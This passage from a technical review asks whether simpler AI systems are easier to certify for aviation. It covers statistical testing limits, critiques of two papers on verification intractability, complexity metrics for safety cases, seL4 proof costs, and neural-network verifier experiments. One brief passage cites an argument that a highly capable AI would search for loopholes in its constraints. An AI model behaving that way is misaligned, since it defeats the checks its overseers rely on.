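| Five 10-bit inputs, 30 ReLUs | 36 years | 1.1 billion | 3 billion |
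| Three 10-bit inputs, 20 ReLUs | 18 minutes | 1 million | 3 billion |

A narrower operating domain doesn't reduce the hours of testing required either, although it can make them more informative. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability only under conditions like those of the test, and a developer can reproduce the conditions on one runway in daylight more faithfully than those on every runway in all weather.

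Splitting a system into simple parts and multiplying their failure rates requires assuming that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But a year of testing without a joint failure shows only that joint failures are rarer than about one in 9,000 hours. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to three similar networks that process images of the same runway.

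### When a simple system needs less testing

Simplicity may give a developer grounds for confidence before the test begins, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this is worth. An observer who knows nothing about the failure rate, and who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, should give even odds that the system will last another *t*₀ hours. For an observer with prior knowledge, which the numbers *a* and *b* describe, the chance of no failure in the next *t* hours is

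((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

If *a* is 1, *b* acts as a number of failure-free hours that the observer assumes before the test. To have even odds of a million more failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand, the observer must assume 999,000 hours in advance, so the test adds almost nothing.

A credit that large is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini list simple design and small changes to a trusted design as possible grounds, but think these usually help less for software than for other products. A good track record is also weak evidence. If a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should still put the chance of failure next time at one in twelve. Statistics on large populations of small, similar programs could support the claim that a program is simple enough to have no faults, but someone would have to collect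 them. In their 2011 article, they add that good development practice is evidence that a system might be perfect, not that it has any particular failure rate. This favours simple systems, because perfection is more believable for a small program than for a large one. Some designs with a simple backup channel rely on this.

A system that makes few decisions also needs less testing. Butler and Finelli consider a program that takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. If it handles ten inputs a second in service, reaching their target takes over a million years of testing. At one input a day it takes 1.3 years, and at one a month only 16 days. Flight controls don't benefit from this because they handle at least ten inputs a second. It could help with an emergency function that seldom acts, provided that testers can reproduce an emergency in a tenth of a second.

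Making failure less serious reduces the amount of testing needed the most. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, and the detector may fail with a probability of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 taxi operations without a miss would be enough to support that figure, and a developer could realistically collect that many.

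Pai calculates the testing from individual pictures instead. The system looks at 12 pictures in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. To meet the target, the network may miss the sign in no more than one picture out of ten, and measuring that miss rate precisely enough takes at least 26,393 independent samples. This number depends on the precision and confidence that the developer wants, and would be the same for a network with 2,000 parameters as for one with 20 million. A few minutes of film will not supply the samples, because consecutive video frames are too alike to be independent.

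Aviation has avoided the billion-hour problem for ordinary software because, as Pai explains, its standards set failure probabilities for hardware only and require a rigorous development process for software. Critics have long found this unsatisfactory. In *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a 10⁻⁹ requirement for its computerised flight controls into a claimed fact. Strigini also grants that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. Pai expects regulators to require probability targets for learned components as well as assurance levels. If they do, developers of highly critical networks will face a statistical burden that developers of conventional software do not, and making the network smaller will not reduce that burden.

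### Two claims that complexity defeats verification

Two recent papers go further and claim that verification must fail once AI becomes complex enough. If they were right, that would be a very strong argument for simple AI.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far a string of bits can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program of about a million bits. In the paper, *x* encodes a single event: an input, the system's output and the safety policy. P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy.

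The theorem covers any formal theory that proves only true statements, can express statements about P and K, and has proofs that a computer can list. For every sufficiently large *n*, such a theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*". The proof is by contradiction. If the theory could prove such a statement for a very large *n*, a program could search the proofs until it found one and then print its *x*. That program would contain little more than the theory and *n*, so it would be much shorter than *n* bits. But K(*x*) > *n* means that no program that short can print *x*. A separate assumption, that compliant strings make up at least a fixed fraction of all strings at infinitely many lengths, guarantees that complex compliant strings exist.

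The theorem holds, but only because the theory cannot prove K(*x*) > *n*, as Chaitin showed in 1974. The argument does not depend on the safety claim P(*x*), so it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant events above a given complexity. For example, if the policy is that a car must never command a speed above 30, a one-line program can check any event against it, even if the camera picture is pure noise and therefore enormously complex. Hasan's recommended remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to every event, would also be impossible if compliance were unprovable.

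The result is not relevant to a real certification task. Most of the complexity of *x* comes from the picture, so a smaller network would hardly change it. An authority also wants to know how the network behaves on all inputs, not just in one event. For a network with finitely many inputs and no memory, testing every input would settle any property that a program can check, even if it took impractically long.

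Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verification becomes intractable as AI grows more capable. The paper assumes that a capable system can represent any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs, that "safe" means no catastrophic output for any input, that more error never means less risk, and that society tolerates less error as capability grows. Its main theorem about verification concerns a system with *m* input bits. Checking whether the system's error rate is within a tolerance is coNP-complete if the tolerance is smaller than 1/2ᵐ. (In coNP, a "no" is quick to check, in this case by finding one unsafe input.)

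To prove this, Yao takes a logical formula and constructs a system that behaves safely on exactly those inputs for which the formula is true. Verifying the system then means showing that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, which is a coNP-complete problem. If the formula is false for even one input, the error rate is at least 1/2ᵐ, which is the reason for the condition on the tolerance.

Like the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, this result shows that some systems are hard to verify, but not whether a given runway camera is one of them. Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a very capable AI will search for loopholes, which makes every deployment a worst case. That is a good reason to check every input, but it doesn't show that the check will be slow for a particular system. The argument also doesn't apply to a runway camera, which does not search for loopholes.

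The condition on the tolerance is a more serious problem. Yao places aviation's 10⁻⁹ inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But 10⁻⁹ is smaller than 1/2ᵐ only if *m* is 29 or less, and a system with 29 input bits has about 540 million possible inputs. At a million tests a second, a developer could try them all in nine minutes. With more input bits, the theorem no longer covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, so greater complexity has the opposite effect to the one Yao describes. Random testing then becomes an option. Three billion tests without an error would bound the error rate per input at 10⁻⁹ for any number of input bits, and would take 50 minutes, provided that the tests resemble real use and the developer knows the right answers. (This is a much weaker guarantee than 10⁻⁹ per hour if the system handles ten inputs a second.)

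Yao also claims that safe ReLU networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, and that training would therefore never find one. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network that is safe by some margin, because all networks with sufficiently similar weights are also safe, and together they occupy a positive volume. In the paper's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

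The paper's most relevant argument for certification is informal. Developers use machine learning when they cannot write out the rules for a task, but verification requires rules to check the system against. This is an obstacle for a camera that has to recognise runways, and shrinking its network would not remove it. It matters much less when a network imitates something engineers have already specified. For example, Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network replaced an existing algorithm, so its developers could compare the two on as many inputs as they liked.

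## Measured effort in safety reviews, proofs and certified software

A developer considering dropping a function will want to know how many hours of work that would save. Worst-case mathematics can't provide this figure, because many systems are much easier than the worst case, but records of actual effort can give a rough estimate. Such records are scarce, and the useful ones cover conventional software and hardware, so they apply only indirectly to learned components.

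### Counting the ways an error can spread

The FAA asked the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to find the point at which an aircraft's electronics become too complex to assure. *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance* (Sheard, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team first tried measuring a system's size, for example in lines of code, but found no clear link between size and safety. The team then measured the safety case instead. Each way that an error can pass from one component to another needs its own argument, so the number of ways should be roughly proportional to the work of reviewing the safety case.

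Their formula uses modes and exit points. A mode is a phase of operation, such as take-off or landing. An exit point is any place, such as an output port, where a failure in one component can affect others. For each exit point, the analyst multiplies the number of kinds of failure that can leave through it by the number of components they can reach. The system's score is the sum over all exit points, components and modes:

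score = Σ modes Σ components Σ exit points (failures that can leave × components they reach)

Sheard and colleagues applied this to a wheel brake system much like the one that Bozzano and colleagues analysed. It has 20 components and a score of 34 in a single mode:

| Component | Number | Exit points each | Failures per exit point | Components reached | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
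| Processor partitions | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Command units, narrow exit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Command units, wide exit | (same 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Pedals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pumps and accumulator | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| All others | 7 | | | | 9 |

If the designers deleted one of the three connections from the wide exit of each command unit, the contribution of those exits would fall from 6 to 4 and the total score from 34 to 32. Making each processor partition handle one of its two kinds of failure internally would instead lower the total from 34 to 30, without removing any parts. Deleting a mode lowers the score the most. If the brakes had separate modes for take-off, landing and taxiing, with every component active in each, the score would be 102, and dropping one mode would reduce it to 68.

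The formula measures only the work of reviewing a design, so a lower score does not mean a safer aircraft. Removing one of the two command units would lower the score by at least 4, but the brakes would then have no backup if the remaining unit failed.

Connections can affect the score far more than the number of components does. If each of the 20 components could send one kind of failure to all the others, the score would be 380. The largest design the team examined had only 28 components but scored about 200. The score also depends on how finely the analyst describes failures. Grouping them coarsely lowers the score but makes each argument in the safety case longer. Sheard and colleagues suspect that the wheel brake model was incomplete, because it gave most components only one or two kinds of failure.

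The formula's main limitation for AI is that it treats every component as a black box. The neural network in a runway camera counts as one component whether it has 2,000 parameters or 20 million. Its contribution to the score depends on how many kinds of wrong output it can produce and how many other components receive them. Removing a function that reads taxiway signs would probably lower the score, but shrinking the network would not. Sheard and colleagues suggest that analysts could weight each component, perhaps by its assurance level or likelihood of error, but the published scores use no weights.

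### How much reviewers can handle

The team needed to know how long a reviewer spends on each possible propagation to turn a score into a limit. One member timed themselves reading two short safety cases, for two designs of a motor that controls engine thrust, twice each. The readings took between 6 and 11 minutes, an average of 0.51 minutes per propagation. The team also calculated a slower rate of 1.31 minutes per propagation from the speed of a careful code inspection, four pages an hour.

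They then imagined an aircraft with 140 subsystems and a total score of 5,110. They assumed that reviewers would go through each subsystem 60 times, for different combinations of hazard and mode, and would spend three hours a working day on the reviews. A team of four would need 3 to 10 years, or about 12 to 40 staff-years.

The FAA spent about 200,000 staff hours over eight years certifying the Boeing 787, the equivalent of 12.5 people working full time. If half of them worked on the electronics, about six reviewers supplied 50 staff-years, enough to review 6,400 propagations at the slower rate or 21,000 at the faster one. Sheard and colleagues therefore call a system with fewer than 6,400 propagations assurable, one with more than 21,000 too complex to assure, and anything in between borderline.

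They also warn readers to treat these limits very cautiously, because they guessed the conversion factors. An appendix to the same report uses slightly different assumptions and puts the lower limit at 2,500. It also estimates that the FAA spent only 20 to 40 staff-years reviewing the 787's electronics. With 20 staff-years, the limits would be about 2,600 and 8,300. More staff-years would raise them further, so "too complex" here means that the authority has too few reviewers, which is a less severe obstacle than having no accepted method at all.

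The two motor designs also provide a small test of the formula, which underestimates the difference in the effort needed to review them. The original design scores 17 and an elegant redesign scores 16, about 6% less, but Sheard and colleagues say the original needs 100% to 200% more effort to review. The redesign includes a hypothetical hardware part that rules out one especially troublesome kind of failure. In the original, that failure imposes extra requirements on several intermediate components, and each requirement needs its own argument, which is work the formula mostly leaves out.

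The gap was smaller in the timed readings, where the original took 10.2 minutes on average, 55% longer than the redesign's 6.6. The length of the safety case (76 statements for the original and 40 for the redesign) was a better guide to effort than the score, but developers don't know that length until late in a project. The team did not revise the formula because they thought the example might be atypical. With only one pair of designs and one reader, the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that eliminating a single bad failure can save more work than deleting many harmless connections.

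The formula also doesn't account for familiarity. *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance* (Sheard, 2017) lists as its first question for future research how much less review a component needs if an authority has already certified it. In an interview, *Reducing Complexity in Software & Systems*, Sheard and Miller distinguish objective complexity, which is the number of parts and how they connect, from subjective complexity, which is how hard people find the system to understand and predict. Subjective complexity falls as people gain experience and better tools. A network with 2,000 parameters is objectively simple compared with an airliner's flight software, but a certification authority may find it subjectively more complex.

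Some problems occur when no component has failed, so the formula doesn't count them. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025) warns that traditional techniques can't adequately analyse today's complex systems, partly because a system's behaviour can't always be explained by examining its individual components. Sheard and colleagues leave hazards from interactions between correctly working parts to later research.

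### The cost of proving a small program correct

The seL4 kernel has one of the most detailed public records of proof effort. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with each other. Klein (2009) describes a proof that everything the kernel's code does is allowed by its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers about 7,500 of them. The team assumed that the rest, which starts up the machine, was correct.

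The team used an abstract specification of 4,900 lines, which describes what the kernel does, and a detailed specification of 13,000 lines, which describes how the kernel does it. A proof of 110,000 lines shows that the detailed specification agrees with the abstract one, and another 55,000 lines show that the C code agrees with the detailed specification.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 11, five times the effort. The team spent another nine person-years on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

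Most of the effort went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every call to the kernel, such as that objects in memory do not overlap. The team proved more than 150, many of which depend on each other. Connecting the two specifications took about eight of the 11 person-years, and 80% of that went into invariants.

Writers often put the effort of verifying seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In the blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project objects that these numbers include reusable libraries and automatically generated proofs.

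The project also shows that a program of a few thousand lines can contain many faults, even when experts write it from a precise specification. Student projects and work on a second version had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could crash the kernel or make it insecure.

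Klein's record is also useful for estimating the cost of recertification, because the team changed the kernel several times and had to repair the proof. Klein (2014) adds a later change to the way the kernel schedules programs:

| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
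| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code changed and 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| New scheduling method | Small edits in almost every part that uses the scheduler | 9 person-months |

The single-use permissions affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort to verify as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but the new feature did so in the middle of other operations. This broke some invariants, so the team had to replace them and prove the replacements for the whole kernel.

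The amount of proof work a change requires therefore depends much more on how many other parts rely on what it alters than on its length. By the same reasoning, a developer who leaves out an independent function, like the combined call, may save only a few days of proof work, while leaving out one that interacts with everything else could save a year.

### Whether proof effort grows with the square of the specification

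There is some evidence that proof effort grows faster than a system's size, so a developer who removed half of the functions would save more than half of the work. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They measured the size of each statement by the number of distinct definitions it depends on, and found that proof length grew with the square of that size.

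A simple model shows why this might happen. The team must show that every operation in a kernel preserves every invariant, so a kernel with ten operations and ten invariants needs 100 checks, and one with 20 of each needs 400.

Write *S* for the size of the specification and suppose that the cost of proof is proportional to *S*². Removing half of the specification then leaves a quarter of the cost. For a project like seL4, the 11 person-years would fall to 2.75. Heiser calculates what happens if the developer keeps all the functions but divides the system into *k* independent parts of equal size. Each part costs (*S*/*k*)², so the total is

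*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*

Two independent halves would therefore take 5.5 person-years instead of 11. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the developer must also specify how the parts interact and prove that they work together. Heiser doubts that the method would help with seL4 at all, because almost everything in seL4 is connected to everything else.

The evidence for the square law is weaker than these calculations make it look. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017), which shares several authors with the original study, explains that the relationship is usually much weaker if the analysis includes definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof. An engineer can only guess which definitions these are before the proof exists. The size of the effect also varied widely between projects. A later check by other researchers found a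 good fit in only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, although software proofs were prominent among the best fits.

Klein and colleagues relate the length of a proof to the effort it takes using another finding, that effort is proportional to the number of lines. They based this finding on a handful of proofs and specifications from seL4. They think total effort probably follows a square law, but they do not yet have a model that could predict the cost of a new project.

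Comparisons between projects are even less reliable. Heiser gives these sizes for four verified systems, in thousands of lines:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | People write the proof with a computer's help |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | Same |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | Same |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | Software searches for the proof |

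CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM but four times as much proof. Ironclad has twice as much specification as SeKVM but only slightly more proof, probably because its developers used automated tools. The difficulty of the property also affects the amount of proof needed. CertiKOS, for example, deals with concurrency, where several operations run at once.

The effort needed to verify even a single program depends on what the developer wants to prove. Heiser's example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. It's easy to prove that the result is in ascending order and has the right length, but a program that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would also pass. The developer must also prove that the result contains the original numbers, each the right number of times, which makes the proof much longer even though the code is the same. A short proof may therefore mean that a system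 is simple, or that its developers proved very little about it.

### Prices for certified software

DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, but these counts don't measure cost, since one objective can take far more work than another. Rough prices exist for Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which has assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7.

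Klein's 2009 paper cites an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for EAL6, which would be $87 million for seL4. Heiser (2023), in *Verification and seL4*, gives $1,000 per line for a slightly higher grade, EAL6+, and credits the figure to the company Green Hills. Klein and Heiser worked on the same project, but the figures they cite differ by a factor of ten. The lower one is more credible because Green Hills has taken an operating system through certification.

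In microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser puts the seL4 project's own costs lower still, at less than $400 per line without the one-off cost of tools. Klein and colleagues concluded that formal verification was already cheaper than full high-assurance certification, but about five times as expensive as good conventional engineering. Both sources have an interest in promoting formal verification, and neither comparison includes the cost of persuading an aviation authority to accept the proof.

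These prices don't show whether simplicity reduces cost more than proportionally. A price per line is based on the assumption that a program half as long costs half as much, so it can't show whether cost actually grows with the square of program length.

Comparing the certification costs of real products would also be misleading. According to Klein's 2014 paper, highly critical code is usually small and relatively simple, and has to meet the strictest requirements. The smallest programs in a list of certified products could therefore easily have the highest cost per line, which might wrongly suggest that simplicity makes certification more expensive. A fair comparison needs a simpler and a more complex version of the same product at the same assurance level. The two motor designs come close, but one depends on a hardware part that does not exist.

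The published records also come mostly from projects that succeeded. One exception is a 1970s project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that tried to verify a secure version of the Unix operating system. According to Klein's 2009 paper, the team completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs in five person-years. Many developers of complicated systems never attempt a proof, so the data probably understate how much effort complexity adds. The systems that researchers do verify are also easier to verify than average for their size. The seL4 team designed the kernel with verification in mind and made 54 changes to the C code to help with the proof, so an ordinary program of the same size, 8,700 lines, might well take more effort.

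In at least one case, complexity stopped certification. The US National Security Agency had published security requirements for separation kernels, which keep the programs on a computer apart. According to Heiser's lecture slides, the agency concluded in March 2010 that commodity hardware was too complex for validation against these requirements to be feasible. It withdrew its support for the requirements and stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above. A smaller kernel would not have helped, because the obstacle was the hardware. The same obstacle could prevent certification of a tiny neural network that runs on a powerful modern processor.

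### Proofs written by AI

Proving software correct takes a lot of work, which is a large part of the argument for keeping it simple, but AI may soon reduce that work. *AI could make formal verification economically viable at scale* (2025) reports that language models can already write proofs of software with guidance from human experts, and predicts full automation within years. Language models have improved since then, so they may now be able to do more.

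A language model's tendency to make things up matters less in writing proofs than in most other work, because a proof checker, which is a conventional program, rejects any step that does not follow. A wrong proof therefore wastes only some computing time, and nobody has to read the correct ones line by line.

In April 2025, Heiser saw almost no chance that automated provers would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. He was referring to programs that search for a proof by systematic calculation, which work well on simple specifications but not on complicated ones. Language models write the same kind of proof people do, including the invariants that took up most of the seL4 team's time, so they may not have the same limits.

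Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automated verifier, about large projects. They report that developers still seldom use such tools in real products because applying them takes so much effort. Dafny already automates much of the proof-writing, which suggests that making proofs easier to write may not be enough to make verification routine.

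The seL4 figures give an idea of how much the case for simplicity might weaken. Suppose that AI makes proofs a hundred times cheaper, that the square law holds, and that the work of writing the abstract specification, which took about four person-months, stays the same and grows in proportion to its length:

| | Full specification | Half the specification | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the proof | 11.3 person-years | 2.9 person-years | 8.4 person-years |
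| AI makes the proof 100 times cheaper | 5.3 person-months | 2.3 person-months | 3 person-months |

Removing half the functions still saves more than half the work, but the saving shrinks from eight years to three months, so a developer might reasonably keep them. Under the square law, the same fall in cost would let a developer with a fixed proof budget verify a specification ten times as long. Repairing a proof after a change would also become cheaper, so developers would have less reason to avoid functions that interact with many others.

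People would still have to validate the specification and check the assumptions behind the proof. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the hardware behaves as described by a model that leaves out the processor's caches. A proof checker does not do this work, which grows with the specification and the hardware. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise predicts that more advanced AI will remove many of the practical barriers to formal verification, but not all.

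Regulators may also limit the savings. According to 120magl's summary, EASA's proposed rules exclude AI verification tools that no human checks independently. A proof checker is independent of the language model but isn't human, so EASA would have to decide whether a check by software is enough.

AI-written proofs help much less with learned components. A language model could prove that the program running a runway-detection network does its arithmetic correctly, but that was never the expensive part, and there would still be no precise definition of a runway.

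## Experiments on smaller and more constrained neural networks

For neural networks, a program called a verifier carries out the proof, so researchers can run it on a network, simplify the network and run it again. This measures the effect of simplicity more directly than the records from seL4 do. Removing neurons has made some proofs feasible, but the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a proof will be. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can be either active or inactive across the inputs that the proof covers. That number depends on the training and the range of inputs as well as on the network's size.

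### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a statement about the output. It tries to prove that the statement is true for every allowed input, or to find a counterexample, an allowed input that makes it false. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, because a single one disproves the statement. If the search fails, they calculate bounds.

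Suppose a network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, so each outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once, which never happens.

The verifier therefore picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive and splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so the total is at most 1. If *x* is below zero, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so the total is again at most 1. Both totals are below 1.5, which completes the proof. In a larger network, some cases would remain undecided. The verifier would split those on another ReLU, calculate new bounds, and repeat until it had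 settled every case or run out of time.

Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the line (*x* + 1)/2 is never below max(0, *x*), and the line (1 − *x*)/2 is never below max(0, −*x*). The two lines add up to exactly 1, so the output cannot exceed 1. This works because both ReLUs depend on the same *x*, and the linear bounds preserve that dependence. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools in this annual contest, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, have converged on combining linear bounds with splitting and running the calculation on graphics processors.

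A ReLU is stable if its input has the same sign for every allowed input to the network, so the verifier doesn't have to check its on and off cases separately. If 280 of a network's 300 ReLUs are stable, the other 20 give at most 2²⁰, or about a million, cases to check. When a network has few inputs, the verifier can also divide the input range into smaller boxes, and more ReLUs become stable inside each box. Halving the range of every input gives four boxes for a network with two inputs, but more than 10⁹²⁴ for a network that takes the 3,072 values in a small colour picture.

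### Removing neurons and removing weights

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then pruned them by deleting parts that contributed little. Their smaller design had 112 hidden neurons. To remove neurons, they added a penalty during training that pushed each neuron's scaling factor towards zero, deleted the neurons with the smallest factors and trained the remainder a little longer. To remove weights, they set the smallest 90% to zero and retrained. They then gave three verification tools ten minutes per query to determine whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could change the network's answer.

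| | Original | Weights removed | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 112 | 112 | 27 |
| Weights | 52,896 | 5,290 | 9,624 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Robustness to a standard attack (higher is better) | 0.322 | 0.346 | 0.170 |
| Queries solved by Marabou | 0 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Queries solved by MIPVerify | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Queries solved by ERAN | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
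| Time for ERAN to calculate bounds only | 2.12 s | 0.23 s | 0.40 s |

Removing weights left the network with fewer weights than removing neurons did, but the verifiers solved fewer queries. Guidotti and colleagues explain that a verifier needs variables and constraints to represent each ReLU. Deleting a weight removes a multiplication but leaves those variables and constraints in place, so the number of possible splits hardly changes. The last row of the table supports this explanation. When ERAN only calculates bounds, without searching through cases, its running time depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic, and removing weights helps more.

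Pruning made the proofs easier but the network worse. The network with 27 neurons made nearly three times as many mistakes as the original, and its robustness score fell by almost half. A query also counted as solved if the verifier found a counterexample, and the team deliberately included pictures on which a simple attack was already known to succeed. A verifier can therefore do well on a pruned network by quickly showing that it is unsafe. Milder pruning was a compromise. With 55 neurons, accuracy was 97.5% and the three tools solved 5, 15 and 17 queries.

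The number of neurons left mattered more than the share removed. When the team halved a larger network from 224 hidden neurons to 111, the tools solved only one query between them, about as few as for the unpruned network of 112. Deleting neurons was not always necessary. When the smaller network was trained with the strongest penalty and kept all 112 neurons, MIPVerify solved 15 queries and ERAN solved all 20, probably because many neurons ended up with only zero weights and the tools could ignore them.

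These results are now mainly of historical interest because verifiers have improved. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that one widely used kind of solver has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. If every extra ReLU doubled the work, a millionfold speed-up would allow only 20 more ReLUs. But the 2025 contest included image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs each, and α,β-CROWN settled 153 of 180 queries about them within a short time limit. The comparison is rough, because 131 of those answers were counterexamples and the queries differed from those of 2020, but it suggests that better methods have avoided most of the doubling.

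### Shrinking a network without changing its answers

A pruned network gives different answers from the original, so its developer has to test it again. Other methods keep the answers the same, including the one in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023), which removes stable ReLUs before verification begins.

The worked example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and five ReLUs. One ReLU is always inactive, so it contributes nothing. Three are always active, so they pass on their inputs unchanged, and together they contribute *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1 to the first output. Only the fifth ReLU is uncertain, and its output is subtracted from that expression to give the first output. A network with three ReLUs can therefore reproduce both of the original's outputs exactly.

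On 12 image networks, removing stable ReLUs reduced the total number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case. But α,β-CROWN ran only about 1.5 times faster and solved 11 more queries out of roughly 360. The gain was probably small because α,β-CROWN does not split on stable ReLUs anyway, so removing them saves only arithmetic. Two other verifiers gained more, including PRIMA, which ran twice as fast and verified 61% more images.

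The reduced network matches the original only within the set of inputs for which the ReLUs are stable, here a small region around one picture. A developer can therefore use it to speed up a proof about that region but cannot install it in the aircraft. The original network must be reduced again for each new picture, but this takes a few seconds at most, so it isn't a serious drawback.

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) describes a method that shrinks networks further by accepting a limited error. It replaces neurons that have nearly the same output with a constant, and widens the bounds by the largest error this could cause. If the reduced network passes, the original must pass too, and if it fails, the program tries again with less reduction. On three networks that classify digits, between 5% and 15% of the neurons remained on average,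 and the method still verified every picture. The method suits pictures because neighbouring pixels are often alike. In one example, it compressed the 3,072 values in a photograph of a truck to 21. This reduction also usually has to be redone for each new set of inputs.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, looked for neurons that a developer could remove whatever input the system might receive. They used the networks of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden ReLUs. Only 4.2% of the neurons were stable over the whole input range. Accepting small errors at individual neurons raised the removable share to at most 4.9%, and the guaranteed limit on the output error was then 525, too loose to be useful.

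Lahav and Katz then divided the range of each input into eight parts, which produced 32,768 boxes, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each box. In a sample of 50 boxes, 70.2% of the neurons were stable on average. They could remove another 12.3% without changing the network's answer, although its confidence could change. Their headline figure is a reduction of up to 71%, but nearly all of the benefit comes from dividing the inputs. Each small network keeps about 50 neurons, so a full set would contain more than 1.6 million, compared with 300 in the original. A developer who installed the set would also have to show that the system always selects the right network.

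The experiment supports narrowing the operating domain more strongly than it supports pruning. Restricting the inputs made most of the network redundant, while a search over the full input range found very few redundant parts. If a system operates only within a small part of its input range, its developer gets this benefit without needing thousands of networks. The benefit varies, however, because some input boxes reduced the network to a single linear function, while in another the researchers could remove only 58% of the neurons.

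### Training and designing networks for verification

Developers can also aim for stable ReLUs from the start, for example by adding a training penalty for each ReLU that is uncertain near the training examples. Training a network to resist small changes in its input may have a similar effect. The networks that Zhong and colleagues reduced include some with such training and some without:

| Network | Trained to resist small changes | ReLUs | ReLUs left after reduction |
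|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, six fully connected layers | No | 1,536 | 992 (65%) |
| Photographs, medium size | No | 14,436 | 7,607 (53%) |
| Digits, large | Yes | 48,064 | 3,251 (7%) |
| Photographs, very large | Yes | 286,820 | 7,207 (3%) |

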